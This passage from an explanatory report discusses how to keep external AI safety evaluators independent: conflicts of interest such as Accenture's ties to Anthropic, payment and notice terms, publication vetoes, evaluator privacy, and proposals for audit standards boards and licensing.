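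Accenture is a harder choice to defend, because it also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. An Accenture evaluator who finds a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues help to sell. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

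The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions for embedded evaluators on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. One condition rules out other significant business between evaluator and developer. The Forum also wants each developer to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. It says evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without management filtering what they say. It also wants developers to limit confidentiality agreements and to have only a limited time to redact findings, on grounds such as security or privacy.

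The condition about disagreement may be the most useful for a field that relies on judgement. If three embedded teams study the same model and one thinks the risk is much higher than the others do, readers of a joint report might see only a moderate conclusion, while separate opinions would let them see the disagreement.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make results useful once companies have promised access. An evaluator might spend a year inside a company, attend every safety meeting and read every message, yet never run a test that a dangerous model would fail. The evaluator's report could truthfully describe "unprecedented access" and still be weak evidence of safety, so readers need to know what the evaluator did with that access.

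### Payment, notice and control of publication

The Illinois Act and the Forum's conditions both forbid payments that depend on the results. This removes the most direct financial incentive for bias, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and thinks that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. Writing that report would reduce the evaluator's expected income next year by $300,000. This can affect even honest evaluators, because they make many close calls, such as whether to describe a finding as "significant", and may favor the developer each time.

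The Act also bars an auditor and a developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, but doesn't define the term. It probably covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a separate contract like Accenture's. A state that wants to prohibit such ties should say so in its law.

Someone other than the developer could pay evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly for now because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In Illinois, the Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. A legislature could collect audit fees the same way and let the state assign the auditors, which would be similar to the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

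*toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests that nonprofit evaluators take money from companies, governments and donors without depending on any one of them. This would reduce financial pressure but not personal ties or the need for access to models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with them. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it.

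Short notice tends to make a model look safer, because evaluators often drop the tests most likely to produce an unwelcome surprise. An evaluator with four days will keep the benchmark that runs overnight and drop the slow search for unusual failures. The same forum post proposes that developers submit a model at least a week before release, which may be enough time for a prepared benchmark suite but is too short for most expert red-teaming.

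A developer that can veto publication of a report may benefit from that power even if it never uses it. An evaluator who knows that the developer must approve the text may soften a sentence in advance to avoid an argument, and there will be no record of the change.

The EU Code protects outsiders who test a model after its release, if they follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer can't retaliate against them, and it normally can't block their findings for more than 30 business days, or six weeks. Even with this limit, a finding made on the day GPT-6 Astra was released could have stayed private for more than half of the 75 days before OpenAI replaced the model.

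*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also need some privacy, because it is difficult to trust their independence or results without it. A developer that can read a red team's prompts as they arrive could block a line of attack before the team has finished exploring it, or train the model on the prompts. The Code restricts this by requiring signatories to get evaluators' permission before storing or analysing the evaluators' test inputs and outputs during pre-release evaluations.

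Standard terms help most with things that outsiders can check, such as the number of days, the form of payment and whether there is a veto. They also spare each evaluator from negotiating alone. But they can lead people to do no more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York City's law on hiring tools gives auditors a reason to meet only its minimum requirements for independence, whether or not these protect the quality of the audit. The result can be "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from a harm or helps to excuse it.

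The value of contract terms also depends on whether the evaluator can insist on them. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, goes too far in describing evaluators as subordinates who depend on developers for access and cooperate until a result requires something the developer won't like. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic and published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But an evaluator is in a weak position if a company can drop it without explanation. Illinois law improves that position slightly from 2028, when a developer can still reject a particular auditor but must have one.

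### Who should write and update the procedures

AI evaluators already have several sets of written procedures, most of them voluntary and written by different authors. Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that this piecemeal approach is insufficient and can do harm, because it multiplies inconsistent standards that people don't follow. They call for a permanent board to develop auditing methods and revise them as AI changes.

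If one standard requires grey-box access, another requires 20 days for testing and a third requires only a signed statement, a developer could choose the third and advertise that it passed an audit. A buyer or legislator who sees the certificate may then stop asking questions. A standing board could decide which standard counts and withdraw it when it stops working.

Having several standards seems to have done limited damage so far. AEF-1, STREAM and the Network's guidance mostly cover different parts of an evaluation, and AEF-1 and the EU Code both specify 20 business days. The danger will grow when laws such as the Illinois Act give companies a reason to look for the easiest accepted standard.

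Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, that would set standards, inspect auditors' work, investigate failures and enforce the rules. One method they suggest is re-performance, in which a second auditor with the same access repeats an audit. If the second auditor found three serious problems where the first found none, the body would learn more about the first auditor's work than it could from a complete set of forms. They think pressure from customers, investors and insurers could encourage companies to follow standards in the meantime.

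Fathom, a US nonprofit, has promoted legislation for "independent verification organizations" that would check AI companies' work. In such a licensing system, the government decides who may verify and what they must achieve, but leaves much of the method to them. Several licensed organisations could try different approaches, and a new one could enter with better tests. But if developers choose their verifier, the most lenient may win the most business. Licensing therefore works only if the government can detect leniency and is willing to revoke licences. Re-performance could help detect leniency here too.

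All three proposals are vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Developers know the most about frontier models and would have the most to gain from influencing the standards. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) recommends a larger role for civil society, whose informal audits could expose harms that official standards miss. Developers would find it harder to prepare for these audits, but civil society groups would see much less without legal rights of access.

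Delay is a problem even for an honest board. The experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A developer that released a model every 75 days, the interval between OpenAI's two Astra models, could release nearly ten between reviews. A board could revise its rules on payment and publication every two years without much harm, since conflicts of interest change slowly. For test methods, it would need a much faster procedure, or would have to leave the methods to evaluators and inspect the results.

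A shortage of experts is probably the most serious short-term obstacle. A board needs people who could run a good red-teaming exercise in order to recognise a careless one, and each expert it hires is one fewer doing evaluations. The drafting chairs, who faced the same shortage in Europe, supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and urged the Commission to copy UK AISI, which recruits experts directly and pays them far more than the usual government salary. A new board could start by re-performing one or two randomly chosen audits a year before it writes detailed rules for all auditors.
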